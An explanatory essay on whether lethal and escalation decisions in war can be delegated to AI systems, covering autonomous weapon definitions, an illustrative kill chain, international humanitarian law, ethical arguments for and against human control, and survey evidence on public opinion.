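# Delegating lethal and escalation decisions to AI systems: human judgment and meaningful human control

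## Which decisions in war can be handed to an AI system

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to sift intelligence, find and rank targets, advise commanders and, in some weapons, attack without a person approving each strike. *Frequently asked questions*, from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), also lists logistics, surveillance and cyber operations among the military uses of AI. Most of the dispute is about decisions on whether to kill particular people or destroy particular things, and whether to escalate a conflict by raising its intensity or widening its scope.

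There are three common positions on whether machines may make decisions to kill. Some people hold that a person must make every such decision. Others would let machines select and attack targets under rules that people have set beforehand. Supporters of meaningful human control ask whether people understand, limit and answer for a weapon's use of force, and don't consider a person's presence alone to be enough.

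### Autonomous weapons, piloted drones and decision support

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. According to the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), the weapon compares sensor readings of such things as heat, shape, speed or radar reflections with a stored "target profile", a general description of a kind of target, such as one type of military vehicle. It strikes when the readings match the profile. The person who activated it does not choose the particular object it hits, and probably will not know beforehand which object that will be, or exactly when and where the strike will happen.

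A weapon does not need AI to find and attack targets without operator input. The US Navy's Phalanx, a radar-guided gun against missiles and aircraft, entered service in 1980. *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, 2026) notes that it searches, tracks, fires and checks the result with no operator input during the engagement. The US defence department defines an autonomous weapon system as one that "once activated, can select and engage targets ...", and *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Lundgren and Wood, 2026) treats this definition as typical of the field. The definition covers weapons that an operator can override, missile interceptors and even landmines. The paper concludes that it works for stating basic norms but is too broad for most other purposes.

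Governments have spent years working on a common description of autonomous weapons at the United Nations' Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems (GGE on LAWS) in Geneva. Under the group's December 2025 draft, the *Rolling text*, a weapon counted as autonomous even if a human operator had set the parameters of the target. The group's chair told a preparatory meeting for the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* that the group had adopted its final report, with an agreed description, by consensus on 4 September 2026. The agreed wording covers systems capable of attacks that result in loss of life. Lundgren and Wood also find this wording too broad, since debris from an intercepted missile can fall on a town.

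A remotely piloted drone falls outside all of these definitions if, as the Turkish news outlet Anews put it in November 2026, a human operator decides on targets and the use of force. Even if the drone steers itself or locks on to a target its pilot has picked, the ICRC would not call it an autonomous weapon, because a person selected the target.

A decision-support system is software that finds, ranks or recommends targets or courses of action and leaves the formal decision to a person. One example is Project Maven, a US defence department programme that runs image recognition over drone video and satellite pictures and passes its annotations to human analysts. Sari distinguishes these systems by their lack of any physical effect of their own, with at least one human decision between their output and an attack. In some cases the operator does little more than confirm the output. Some products,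 such as Lattice, a command system from the US company Anduril, only partly fit this description. Lattice merges sensor feeds and recommends actions, but according to *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (Davidovic, 2026), it can also send orders to connected weapons, including autonomous ones.

### The kill chain, followed on one convoy

The kill chain is the sequence from finding and identifying a target to attacking it and assessing the result. For targets known in advance, NATO planners use a slow cycle that moves candidates through a series of lists, with checks at each stage. For unexpected targets, they use a compressed sequence: find, fix, track, target, engage, exploit, assess. In an invented case that illustrates each step, a surveillance drone is circling at dusk over a country road behind enemy lines.

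In the *find* step, an analyst watching the infrared picture notices four warm shapes moving in line without headlights. Image recognition software like Project Maven's could flag them without anyone watching the screen.

In the *fix* step, staff establish where the vehicles are and what they are. Radar puts the first one at 45 miles an hour and the camera puts it at 38. A patrol has reported a small convoy, but someone asks for fuel in an intercepted message for more trucks than the camera shows. An analyst must work out whether these reports all describe the same vehicles. Davidovic, whose paper uses mismatches like these, expects that software built on a language model (the kind of AI behind chatbots) could do this work. It could attribute the two speeds to one truck measured by two instruments, and flag the discrepancy in the number of trucks as significant in itself, where older software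 would average it away.

In the tracking step, an operator keeps a camera on the trucks and calls in a second drone as the light fades. Software could switch between sensors without an operator's approval.

In the *target* phase, staff check that the trucks are a lawful military objective and that the rules of engagement permit a strike. They choose a weapon and a moment, and an authorized officer approves the strike. Software could match the trucks to a profile, rank them against other targets and propose the weapon. Sari considers quality control of intelligence harder to automate, because judging whether intelligence is credible usually takes a qualitative assessment.

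In the *engage* step, the crew fire after confirming that the trucks in their sights are the ones the officer approved, a check soldiers call positive identification. An autonomous weapon sent to the same stretch of road would attack whatever matched its truck profile.

In the *exploit and assess* step, staff gather any intelligence the strike yields and judge the damage. Software could compare images from before and after and propose a second strike.

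It is hard to say when in this story somebody decided to kill. Sari describes target selection as repeated filtering that gradually narrows a pool of candidates, and argues that a machine could in principle take over any one of the activities involved, although no existing system automates them all. For the convoy, the most important filter may have come early. Once an analyst or a program has merged four untidy reports into a single track labelled "enemy convoy", much of what the officer will later approve is already settled.

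### In, on and out of the loop

Human involvement in a weapon's use is usually described as "in", "on" or "out of" the loop. With a person in the loop, the weapon does nothing until that person acts. With a person on the loop, it can proceed by itself while someone supervises and can step in. With people out of the loop, it selects and attacks targets on its own once activated. *Warfare* (2026), an encyclopedia entry, treats the difference between "on" and "out of" as one of degree. A sentry gun that fires at anything moving in its zone has an off switch, so a commander could claim to be on the loop. The same is true of Phalanx and Israel's Iron Dome missile defence, but both work so much faster than a person can monitor and react that the ability to intervene may make little difference.

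Another weakness of the labels is that they describe only the moment of attack. An officer who approves the convoy strike from a single screen is in the loop, even if software found the trucks, reconciled the reports and discarded the one that didn't fit the others. A ship's captain who switches on an automatic gun for ten minutes, in open sea, against incoming missiles, is out of the loop for each shot, despite having decided nearly everything that matters about those shots. Sari proposes basing definitions on how the work is divided between operator and system, which is a better guide to who shaped the result.

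### What the law requires of an attacker

Three rules of international humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, apply to every attack, and each requires someone to make an assessment.

- Distinction: attackers may strike only combatants and military objectives, and never civilians, civilian objects, or soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. Somebody has to judge what this person or object is doing at this time.
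- Proportionality: attackers must not launch a strike if they expect civilian harm that would be excessive in relation to the concrete military advantage they anticipate. Somebody has to forecast both and weigh one against the other.
- Precautions: those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective, and take feasible steps to spare civilians. Somebody has to judge how reliable the information is and what else they could find out before firing.

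The convoy is a hard case under all three. A tank or a warship is a military objective by nature, and its status seldom changes. A requisitioned civilian truck is a military objective only while soldiers are using it. The ICRC gives a similar example. A weapon with a profile for the utility trucks that enemy soldiers drive carries a high risk of striking similar trucks full of fleeing civilians, whereas a merchant ship is much less likely to trigger a weapon built to recognise a military submarine. In keeping with this difference, armed forces typically use autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, mostly where no civilians are present and almost always with a supervisor who can intervene. Mines are the main exception, and their consequences were bad enough that many states banned anti-personnel mines.

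Lawyers disagree about when targets must be verified. The ICRC holds that an attack begins when a person activates the weapon, so that person must judge in advance every strike it might make, across the whole area and for as long as it stays active. Sari argues that the duty to verify applies to the specific target the weapon selects, and that nobody can fully meet it before the weapon has found that target. On Sari's view, some verification must happen after launch, and the machine must do it if no person is watching by then. That is hard to reconcile with the ICRC's position that only people may determine whether an attack is lawful.

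### Escalation

A strike on four trucks may draw another country into the war if the passengers turn out to be its officers. Escalation is an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict, up to the use of nuclear weapons. De-escalation is a step toward reducing either, such as a pause in the fighting, a concession or a withdrawal.

The best-known image of escalation comes from *On Escalation* (1965) by Herman Kahn, an American nuclear strategist, who described it as a ladder with 44 rungs. The lowest rung is a crisis with little more than hostile gestures, and the highest is unrestrained nuclear war. The ladder includes thresholds, such as the first use of a nuclear weapon, that both sides can recognise as the start of a different kind of conflict. It divides the path to all-out war into separate choices, and at each rung a government can escalate, wait or de-escalate. Both governments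 are making these choices, and one may mistake the other's warning for preparation for an attack.

An escalation decision differs from a targeting decision because it depends on things that no sensor can measure. A better camera might show whether trucks are carrying soldiers, but it can't show how a rival government will interpret a strike on them. That depends on the government's fears and intentions, and on what it believes the attacker intends, and nobody can write a target profile for these.

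### Four degrees of delegation

The loop labels cover only the moment of attack, so a scale that covers both targeting and escalation is more useful. Its four degrees differ in what happens if no person takes further action.

| Degree | What happens without further human action | The convoy | An international crisis |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system informs | Nothing | It reports four vehicles heading north | It summarises a rival's troop movements |
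| The system recommends | Nothing | It ranks the convoy first and proposes a drone strike | It proposes a higher state of alert |
| The system acts unless stopped | The action goes ahead after an interval | It will strike in sixty seconds unless an officer cancels | It raises the alert unless a commander refuses |
| The system acts alone | The action goes ahead | It attacks whatever matches the profile | It retaliates when preset conditions hold |

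Software that informs or recommends is decision support. A weapon that attacks on its own, or attacks unless a person stops it, is an autonomous weapon system, and the US definition explicitly includes weapons under such human supervision. A single system can have different degrees of autonomy for different tasks, for example by moving cameras on its own but only recommending strikes. Even a system that only informs can strongly influence an officer's decision by leaving information out, so influence does not always increase with autonomy.

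### Language models and agents in armed forces

A language model is an AI system trained on very large amounts of text. Given a passage, it produces a continuation piece by piece, which lets it answer a question, summarise a report or give reasons for a recommendation. An agent is a language model connected to tools and memory so that it can plan and carry out steps towards a goal. In Davidovic's account, an agent takes an instruction in ordinary language, breaks it into smaller tasks, uses a tool such as a database search or a sensor command, examines the result, and repeats the cycle until it meets the goal. It may also stop to ask a person.

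Older command software had to be given its goals in advance as coded conditions, such as a rule to send an alert when something crosses a perimeter. With an AI agent, a commander could say halfway through an operation that one of the trucks may be carrying a hostage, and ask which one. The agent could search the camera feeds, find a patch of blue that matches the hostage's clothing in three of them, and return a probable answer with its reasons. Davidovic sees both the military appeal and the danger in this capacity for initiative and interpretation. The danger is that such an agent, which only informs on the scale above, has still chosen where to look and decided what the blue patch means.

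Armed forces are moving in this direction. In its AI strategy of 9 January 2026, which Davidovic quotes, the US defence department promises to develop and test agents that help run battles and advise commanders, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". Within days, the department's Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the armed forces, offered a $100 million prize for "orchestrators", software that turns a commander's plain-language orders into tasks for autonomous vehicles. Davidovic adds that the 2026 war on Iran helped reveal how widely the US military already uses language models.

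It is much less clear how far down the kill chain these models are used. Davidovic knows of no public evidence that Lattice runs on a language-model agent, and infers the spread of such agents partly from stated plans and from their use in civilian industry. There is even less public information about individual attacks, and Anews notes that it does not always establish how far people took part.

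## The case for keeping every decision to kill with a person

The strictest view of delegation is that a person must decide on every killing. In *On banning autonomous weapon systems*, Asaro (2012) argues that states, armies and individual soldiers have a duty not to give a machine the power to start using lethal force unless a person has judged, in each case, that the killing is morally and legally legitimate. Peter Asaro is a philosopher of technology who co-founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, which began calling for talks on a ban in 2009.

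The duty Asaro describes still allows extensive use of software. In the convoy example, a program could do everything up to proposing a strike, but a person would have to take over at the "target" and "engage" steps. That person needs training, good information and time to think, and must expect to answer for the result. Asaro writes that a badly trained operator who pushes a button to approve targets as they stream past on a screen "may be no better than an automaton". He would let negotiators decide whether to exempt missile defences from a ban.

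The case for keeping decisions to kill with a person has to hold even if machines make fewer mistakes than soldiers, as some supporters of the machines expect. Asaro separates whether a machine could make these decisions acceptably from whether it should make them at all. If software became better than any soldier at telling fighters from civilians, he would have it advise the soldier. People who share his conclusion rely on four independent arguments, about dignity, reasons, responsibility and mercy.

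### Dignity

One argument is that killing someone is permissible only if whoever decides has considered what that person's death would mean. A machine can't consider this, because it doesn't understand what a life is. Anyone it kills therefore suffers a wrong in addition to death, even a soldier whom the other side could lawfully shoot.

Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial killing, argued in a 2013 report to the UN Human Rights Council that a human being must make the decision to kill and take responsibility for each life lost. He wrote that machines "lack morality and mortality" and so should not hold power over life and death. Heyns called this an overriding consideration. If it is inherently wrong for a machine to decide whom to kill, no amount of technical skill can make it right, and it wrongs enemy fighters as well as civilians.

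Asaro's version is more legal. To judge proportionality, a commander weighs lives against a military objective, and neither has a fixed value that a programmer could look up. The commander settles those values partly by weighing them. Asaro compares this with a trial, where the accused can question whether a rule fits the case and appeal to another person's understanding. With an automated judge, the accused would lose that chance even if the verdicts were more accurate. Similarly, he argues, nothing guarantees that a killing is not arbitrary unless a person controls it and answers for it. The comparison is weaker than he allows, because soldiers under artillery fire can't appeal to the people firing at them either.

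A more damaging objection is that the weapon is only a tool. In *Robots and Respect*, a 2016 article that ends by supporting a ban, Robert Sparrow takes this objection more seriously than most opponents of the weapons do. He starts from the philosopher Thomas Nagel's view that even in war, whatever we do to people must be aimed at them as persons. If a robot decides whom to attack, nobody seems to stand in that relation to the victim. But an officer who fires a cruise missile at a set of coordinates doesn't know who is there, and a soldier who lays a mine can't know who will step on it. If these people can still respect those they kill, even though their weapons don't understand what a life is, then it seems the officer who launches an autonomous weapon can too.

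Sparrow first replies that people who praise these weapons for making complex decisions unaided can't comfortably also call them mere tools. He relies more heavily on a second reply, that a way of killing can itself express disrespect. Mutilating an enemy's corpse causes the dead no pain, but it is a war crime because it shows contempt for their humanity, and custom partly determines what counts as mutilation. He says most people already feel that sending a robot to kill someone shows profound disrespect. If so, the officer who launches the robot does stand in a relation of contempt to the victim.

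He admits that this makes the case "much weaker than critics might prefer", though he still thinks it strong enough to justify a treaty. It is weaker because customs change. If people came to regard robot sentries as they now regard artillery, using one would no longer express contempt, and this form of the argument would no longer hold. Asaro avoids the problem by treating the requirement of human judgment as part of what law and justice are, but he then has to answer the tool objection directly. Others would rather not argue from dignity at all. Sharkey (2018), in *Autonomous weapons systems, killer robots and human dignity*, names Birnbacher and Pop among these critics.

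### Acting for the right reasons

Suppose an army learns that one of its most reliable soldiers is a sociopath. He always follows the rules of engagement and has never shot a civilian, but he does not care about the moral reasons behind the rules. Most people would be uneasy about sending him into battle, and far more uneasy about an army that recruited only soldiers like him. Now suppose another soldier enlisted because he wants to kill members of an ethnic group he hates, but he too kills only lawful targets.

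Some philosophers use these two soldiers to argue that a justified killing requires the right reasons as well as the right target. The killer must act, for example, because the target threatens other people. Just war thinkers since Augustine have called for a right intention of this kind. They argue that a machine can't have one because it can't treat anything as a reason: it doesn't consider anything or have beliefs about what counts in favour of an action. However accurate it becomes, they conclude, it will resemble the sociopath in killing without the right reasons.

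Motives seem to matter here, despite the objection that soldiers kill as agents of a state and not on their own account. A police officer also acts for the state, and people still care whether she fired at a dangerous man to protect bystanders or because she had been hoping for an excuse.

Landmines pose a harder problem for this argument. An ordinary mine explodes under anyone. A mine with sensors that let it explode only under soldiers would, in a sense, choose its victims, and would do so without reasons. The argument therefore implies that the mine with sensors has a moral defect the ordinary one lacks, even though it spares children. Philosophers who defend the argument accept this implication, but reply that the defect is one serious consideration among others and that saving enough lives could outweigh it.

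This reply is reasonable, but it supports only a strong presumption against autonomous weapons, which a good enough machine might overcome, and not the unconditional ban that Asaro wants. The tool objection also applies here, since the commander who launches the weapon has reasons, good or bad, and it isn't obvious why the weapon needs its own. The best answer is probably that the commander's reasons concern the mission, and nobody has a reason for killing this particular truck driver.

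### The responsibility gap

In his 2007 article *Killer Robots*, Sparrow argued that fighting justly requires someone who can fairly be held responsible for wrongful deaths, so armies must not use a weapon that leaves nobody in that position. An autonomous weapon might, for example, bomb a column of soldiers who have already surrendered. The programmers would not have foreseen the attack if the system learned much of its behaviour after they had finished. The commander would not have picked the target or been able to predict that the weapon would, and punishing the machine would make no sense.

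Heyns considered who could be held responsible when an autonomous weapon kills unlawfully. A commander is responsible for a subordinate's crime only if he knew or should have known it was coming and failed to prevent it, or failed to punish it afterwards. Few commanders may understand the software well enough to foresee what it will do. Manufacturers could be made to pay damages, as they are for faulty products, but the victims would have to sue in a foreign country, often without money. Many people build such a weapon, and perhaps none of them understands how all its parts interact. Heyns concluded that if none of them can suitably be held responsible, the weapon should count as unlawful.

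He also listed remedies. Armies could name a responsible person before each launch, fit the weapon with recorders and review the footage after every lethal use. Lawmakers could divide responsibility among several people, rewrite the rules on commanders, or put more of the burden on the state. An obvious objection, then, is that lawmakers can close the gap by changing the law. The reply is that these measures supply someone to punish without making that person guilty, as when a lieutenant who signed for the weapon goes to prison for something nobody could have foreseen.

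Even so, the responsibility gap looks smaller on inspection. If nobody could foresee what the weapon would do, the commander was reckless to send it near people and can fairly be blamed. If its behaviour was predictable, the commander is responsible in the ordinary way. Asaro himself calls it unethical to design systems that leave no accountable agent, so designers bear some responsibility too. The gap remains when a careful commander uses a well-tested weapon that fails in a way no reasonable test would have revealed. Truck brakes sometimes fail like that too, and people don't usually think this makes it immoral to use trucks.

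By 2016 Sparrow himself suspected that his argument needed a richer kind of autonomy than most planned weapons would have. Some weapons in early development seemed to him to have no agency and merely pass on their commanders' intentions. For weapons with more agency, The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* argues that engineers have a reason to build robots that recognise blame and respond appropriately, because a robot able to tell friend from foe will sometimes get it wrong. That might well produce a better robot, but a bereaved family would still have nobody to hold to account.

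### Mercy

In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), the political theorist Michael Walzer collected stories of soldiers who had an enemy in their sights and didn't want to fire. George Orwell, fighting in Spain, saw a man run along the top of a trench holding up his trousers with both hands. Orwell had come to shoot fascists, but the man looked to him like a fellow creature, so he let him go. Robert Graves, in the First World War, saw a German soldier taking a bath. He disliked the idea of shooting a naked man, so he handed his rifle to a sergeant, who shot the German. Walzer accepted that the rules of war permitted killing all these "naked soldiers", but he was interested in the soldiers' reluctance to do it.

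Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who writes about military technology, describes a mission in Afghanistan in *Army of None* (2018). His small team was hiding on a mountainside when a girl of about five or six came up from a village with two goats. She walked slowly around them, glancing over, and left. The team later realised that the chirping they had heard came from a radio she was using to report their position. Fighters soon arrived, and after a firefight the team had to call for extraction. None of them had suggested shooting her. Scharre believes that the law would have allowed it, and that a robot programmed to follow the law exactly would have killed her.

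He may be wrong about the law. According to ICRC guidance that Asaro quotes, a civilian loses protection through an act that is likely to harm one side's military operations, causes that harm directly, and is meant to help the other side. Radio reports on a hidden team plausibly meet all three conditions, and none depends on age. But the guidance adds that the kind and degree of force must still be lawful, and a lawyer could argue that killing a small child was never necessary. If the law did protect the girl, her case would show only that a machine has to apply the whole law. The argument from mercy needs cases where the law allows the killing, and Walzer's bather is a clearer example.

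Much depends on whether sparing him would have been a duty, a lapse, or only permitted. If it was a duty, engineers can in principle program it, and mercy gives no special reason to keep a person in charge. If it was a lapse, a soldier who spared him failed his own side, because the man in the bath may kill somebody the next morning, and the sergeant who took the rifle from Graves was arguably doing his job. The argument works best if sparing him was only permitted, so that a soldier who fired wronged nobody but one who held back did something good. On that reading, a machine that never spares anyone doesn't wrong the people it kills, but an army that relies on such machines gives up a kind of mercy worth keeping.

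Heyns grants that soldiers are capable of depravity and that robots would not kill out of panic or revenge. But soldiers can also do more than the rules demand and show some grace and compassion. If armies replace them with machines built never to fall below the legal minimum but unable to go beyond it, he fears that we "may risk giving up on hope for a better world".

An engineer might answer by programming the system never to fire on a child or on anyone who is undressed and unarmed. Such rules could save lives, and more evenly than soldiers do, since Graves would not shoot the German in the bath but the sergeant who took his rifle did. It is doubtful that this would still be mercy, which is usually a response to a particular person by someone who could harm them and chooses not to. If anyone is merciful here, it is whoever wrote the rule, much as a government is merciful when it declares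 an amnesty. The rule also covers only what its author imagined, and nobody would have thought of a man holding up his trousers. An enemy could also learn the rule and send children out with radios because the machines won't shoot them.

None of this would matter much to the person spared, who survives either way. The argument is also weakest when soldiers never see the people they kill, because a gun crew firing at a map reference has no more chance to be merciful than a machine does.

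### What the ICRC, the campaigners and the Pope want

The best-known opponents of autonomous weapons at first took a position close to Asaro's. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that Human Rights Watch coordinated, began in April 2013 by demanding a pre-emptive ban on developing, producing and using fully autonomous weapons, according to Human Rights Watch's *Shaking the Foundations*. Ethik und Militär's *The Need for a Preemptive Prohibition on Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2014) called these weapons a new method of warfare that "should never come into existence". Heyns proposed only that individual countries suspend work on them.

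Their positions in 2026 are narrower. In June, the ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* stated that the organisation does not seek to ban all autonomous weapons. It wants to prohibit weapons that behave unpredictably and weapons that target people directly. It would restrict the rest by type of target, area, duration, situation and scale. Under these rules, a ship's gun could still shoot down missiles without a person approving each shot.

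Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (August 2026) also demands a ban on "anti-personnel" systems, those aimed at people, and criticises governments at the treaty talks in Geneva for not addressing them. The ICRC wants much the same rule but considers it closer to adoption. It calls the draft from those talks a robust framework and presents a ban on targeting people as part of an approach that already has wide support.

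Human Rights Watch (2026) issued a joint statement with Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots on 12 November, calling for a treaty that prohibits certain autonomous weapons and regulates others. The statement does not single out weapons aimed at people. Since Stop Killer Robots also signed it, the omission probably reflects the statement's purpose of getting negotiations started.

Pope Leo XIV has stayed closer to the original moral claim. In his message for the World Day of Peace on 1 January 2026, he accused political and military leaders of shirking responsibility by delegating decisions about life and death to machines. He did not distinguish, as the ICRC does, between weapons that target people and weapons that target things.

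The line between targeting people and targeting objects fits awkwardly with the arguments for keeping a person in charge. An autonomous weapon that attacks anything matching its truck profile targets vehicles, so the ICRC would restrict it but might still allow it. The drivers still die without anyone having considered their lives. Asaro's rule covers them, because it applies to every use of force that takes a life. The line makes more sense as a practical safeguard, because a tank seldom stops being a lawful target, while judging whether a person has stopped being one takes interpretation. Sparrow's argument may also support the line. Heyns records the complaint that these weapons treat people as vermin to be exterminated, which describes a machine that targets people by their body heat better than one that targets tanks.

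### Public opinion in nine countries

Sparrow's argument depends on what most people feel about robots that kill, so surveys are directly relevant to it. For *Beyond Killer Robots*, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) had the polling company Ipsos survey 9,000 people online in January 2026, with 1,000 each in China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States. They registered their hypotheses before collecting data. Respondents rated six military uses of AI on a seven-point scale from "not at all appropriate" to "completely appropriate". The uses differed in whether they involved lethal force and how much they left to the machine.

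| Role of the AI | Non-lethal use | Lethal use |
|---|---|---|
| Decision support | Analyses satellite images to find enemy supply routes | Identifies potential targets for air strikes |
| Human in the loop | Recommends safe evacuation routes during combat | Suggests attack options during combat |
| Autonomous | Controls drones that disrupt enemy communications | Detects and destroys enemy units without human intervention |

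Support was higher for non-lethal uses than for lethal ones and fell as the machine did more. The autonomous system that destroys enemy units had the least support in all nine countries. People who believed on principle that machines should never make life-and-death decisions were less willing to accept that system, but this belief had little bearing on their view of military AI in general. The best predictor of overall support was whether people thought AI benefits society, followed by how ready they were to see their country use force. Contrary to the researchers' expectation, respondents who saw greater risks in AI were more supportive of its military use. Jungherr and colleagues suggest that some of them may regard it as dangerous but necessary.

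This gives the strict view some limited support. A weapon can rank last among six uses without most people rejecting it. Each combination of lethality and automation appeared in only one scenario, so some of the gap between the evacuation-route and enemy-unit scenarios may come from other differences between them. "Enemy units" could mean tanks or people, so the results don't show whether the public shares the ICRC's special concern about weapons that target people. The sample also leaves out Ukraine, Russia and Israel, where experience of war might have changed the answers.

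Public opinion has some standing in law. The Martens Clause, a long-established provision of humanitarian law, appeals to the "dictates of public conscience", and a consistent finding across nine countries is at least relevant evidence of what those dictates are. But opinion can't settle whether being killed by a machine wrongs the victim, as Asaro argues, because the answer doesn't depend on how many people approve of such killings or are disgusted by them.

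Public opinion matters more for Sparrow, because he argues from custom. But he needs people to object because the weapon insults those it kills. The survey asked a similar question, whether autonomous weapons violate fundamental ethical norms, but it did not ask about insult or disrespect. A respondent who expected the system to malfunction could have given it the same low rating. The link with general attitudes to AI may also be a problem for him. If people grow fonder of AI in their daily lives, they may object less to autonomous weapons, which would weaken the custom he relies on.

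## The case for letting machines select and attack targets

Supporters of autonomous weapons usually start with the people armies kill by mistake. They argue that if a machine would hit fewer civilians than soldiers do, an army that insists on using soldiers accepts extra deaths to keep the decision with a human. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, is the best-known advocate of this view, and the US Army paid for part of his research. In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010), he argued that a machine only has to behave more ethically than soldiers do. He was convinced that it could, though he didn't expect it to be perfect.

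### Arkin's comparison with soldiers

A soldier who sees a man at a window holding something long may die if he waits to find out what it is. A robot doesn't need the same protection, so its commander can have it hold fire until it's clear what the man is holding, even if the robot is lost. Arkin adds that a robot feels no fear or anger and has no urge to avenge dead friends. It also doesn't get tired. It could carry sensors that no person has, such as radar that sees through walls, and combine reports from many sources faster than any soldier. A robot working alongside soldiers could also report their crimes, which might deter some soldiers from committing them.

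Arkin also expects machines to avoid "scenario fulfilment", the tendency of people under stress to fit new information into a story they already believe. His example is the USS Vincennes, a US cruiser whose crew shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing 290 people. The crew thought the aircraft was descending to attack them, although the ship's own system had recorded it climbing.

His evidence on how soldiers behave comes mainly from an anonymous survey of 1,320 soldiers and 447 Marines that the US Army surgeon general's office conducted in Iraq in 2006.

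| Answer | Soldiers | Marines |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed that troops should treat noncombatants with dignity and respect | 47% | 38% |
| Did not agree that they would report a comrade who injured or killed an innocent noncombatant | 45% | 60% |
| Would report a comrade for needlessly damaging private property | 43% | 30% |
| Had faced ethical situations in which they did not know how to respond | 28% | 31% |

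About a tenth of the troops said they had hit or kicked a noncombatant, or damaged Iraqi property, when they didn't need to. Those with high levels of anger were nearly twice as likely to have done so. An official quoted in the U.S. Army's *Defense Department Releases Mental Health Assessment Findings* said that troops with hostile thoughts had not acted on them, and credited their leaders. That is hard to reconcile with the tenth who admitted abuse, a figure reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Long tours in Iraq may be a minefield for mental health*.

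The survey supports Arkin's claim that anger makes soldiers behave worse, but it is weak evidence about targeting. Most of its questions concern attitudes, and the abuse it records is mostly the kind that happens during house searches and at checkpoints, so replacing a pilot with software would prevent none of it. *Crimes of Dispassion* (Renic and Schwarz, 2023) opposes these weapons but contains better evidence for Arkin's view. It cites work by the analyst Larry Lewis that attributes close to half of the civilian casualties US forces caused in Afghanistan to misidentification. Better sensors and a willingness to wait might well reduce such mistakes.

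Arkin also cites interviews with 400 American soldiers from the Second World War. Only 15% had fired at the enemy in an engagement, although 80% had the chance. Historians have since questioned these figures. If the figures are right, they also pose a problem for his argument, because soldiers who hold their fire spare people, and machines would have no reluctance to fire.

Kevin Jon Heller, a professor of international law in Copenhagen, argued that critics of autonomous weapons compare machines with a soldier who sees accurately, reasons well and never panics, and that psychologists have shown no such person exists (Heller, 2023). In *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, Heller (2025) argues that a state may use an autonomous weapon in a given combat situation only if the state can show that the weapon can comply with the law at least as well as soldiers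 would there. He thinks weapons could meet this standard fairly soon at sea and in the air, but that in close fighting in cities it may take decades or never happen.

Heller accepts that some cases need a person's judgment, such as two boys playing with toy guns. But he argues that the law depends mostly on what is visible. A soldier in uniform is a lawful target whatever he privately intends, and a soldier who wants to surrender has not done so until he raises his hands or a white flag. Recognising these signs means classifying what one sees, which people are not especially good at.

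Arkin's proposal is narrower than his reputation suggests. In 2010 he listed "daunting problems" that he had not solved, including how to tell fighters from civilians and how to turn the law into something a machine can compute. His laboratory had tested a prototype only in simulation. In *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant* (2013), he recommended using lethal autonomous weapons alongside soldiers, in tightly limited situations in wars between states. He did not recommend them for the counterinsurgencies of the time, and he supported a moratorium until they met international standards. But if they ever outperformed soldiers, he thought armies might have a moral duty to use them, much as Human Rights Watch had urged the use of precision-guided bombs in cities. Others go further and claim that any prohibition would be morally counterproductive, according to *War criminality*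 (2022), which argues against them. Its publisher, Article 36, wants to prohibit some of these weapons.

### Accuracy outside the laboratory

Heller's prediction depends on how good the machines become. In *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason*, Schwarz and Renic (2025) traced two of the figures in his 2023 article to their sources. A figure of 94.78% accuracy in recognising objects came from a technology company's own material. A claim of "nearly 95% certainty" in spotting weapons came from a promotional video for a scanner that looks for concealed guns in shopping malls and hotels.

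Even a true accuracy rate of 95% can mislead. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 fighters are hiding among 1,000 people in a market district, and that software classifies 95% of the fighters and 95% of the civilians correctly. It flags 19 fighters, but also 5% of the 980 civilians, which is 49 people, so nearly three-quarters of those it flags are civilians. On a base where almost everyone is a fighter, nearly everyone the same software flagged would be a fighter. A soldier with the same error rate would do just as badly in the market, so Heller has good reason to insist on comparing soldiers and software situation by situation.

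Battlefields also differ from the images engineers use to train the software. Schwarz and Renic list bad weather, odd camera angles and cluttered backgrounds, and quote the researcher Paddy Walker, who warns that even slightly unfamiliar data can confound such a weapon. An enemy will supply unfamiliar data on purpose, for example by hiding a launcher in a furniture van, driving military trucks among refugees' trucks, or tampering with the software's training data.

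Heller replies that soldiers have biases too, and that no army can train its soldiers for every situation they will face. Software can train on far more situations because it doesn't need breaks. Training also can't reproduce the fear of death that soldiers feel in combat, which software will never feel.

This is a fair reply about the average error, but it doesn't address how errors are distributed. What fools one soldier may not fool the next, but every copy of a program has the same flaw, so an enemy who finds it can exploit it against all of them at once. The lawyer Marta Bo, another of Heller's critics, adds that there are few statistics on how often people make targeting errors. Heller points to psychological studies and to records of how accurately soldiers shoot. Accurate shooting does spare bystanders, but those records don't show whether soldiers chose the right person to shoot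 at.

### Deciding before launch

Someone can accept that people must judge whether to kill and still deny that they must make that judgment at the last moment. In *Out of the Loop* (2013), Schmitt and Thurnher, two military lawyers at the US Naval War College, note that even a fully autonomous weapon needs someone to program its parameters and someone to choose to use it in a particular place. The philosopher Deane Baker concludes that people always make the decision to kill and never delegate it to a machine.

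For the convoy on the country road, people would make this judgment in stages. Engineers decide how closely a vehicle must match the truck profile before the weapon may fire. Testers run it against ambulances, buses and burnt-out wrecks, and count its mistakes. Lawyers help write the rules of engagement. The commander checks that civilians have left the area, then launches the weapon with orders to hit at most four trucks, on six miles of road, between 9.00 and 9.40 that evening. People would then have spent weeks on the decision without being under fire, whereas a pilot watching the road might have had ten seconds.

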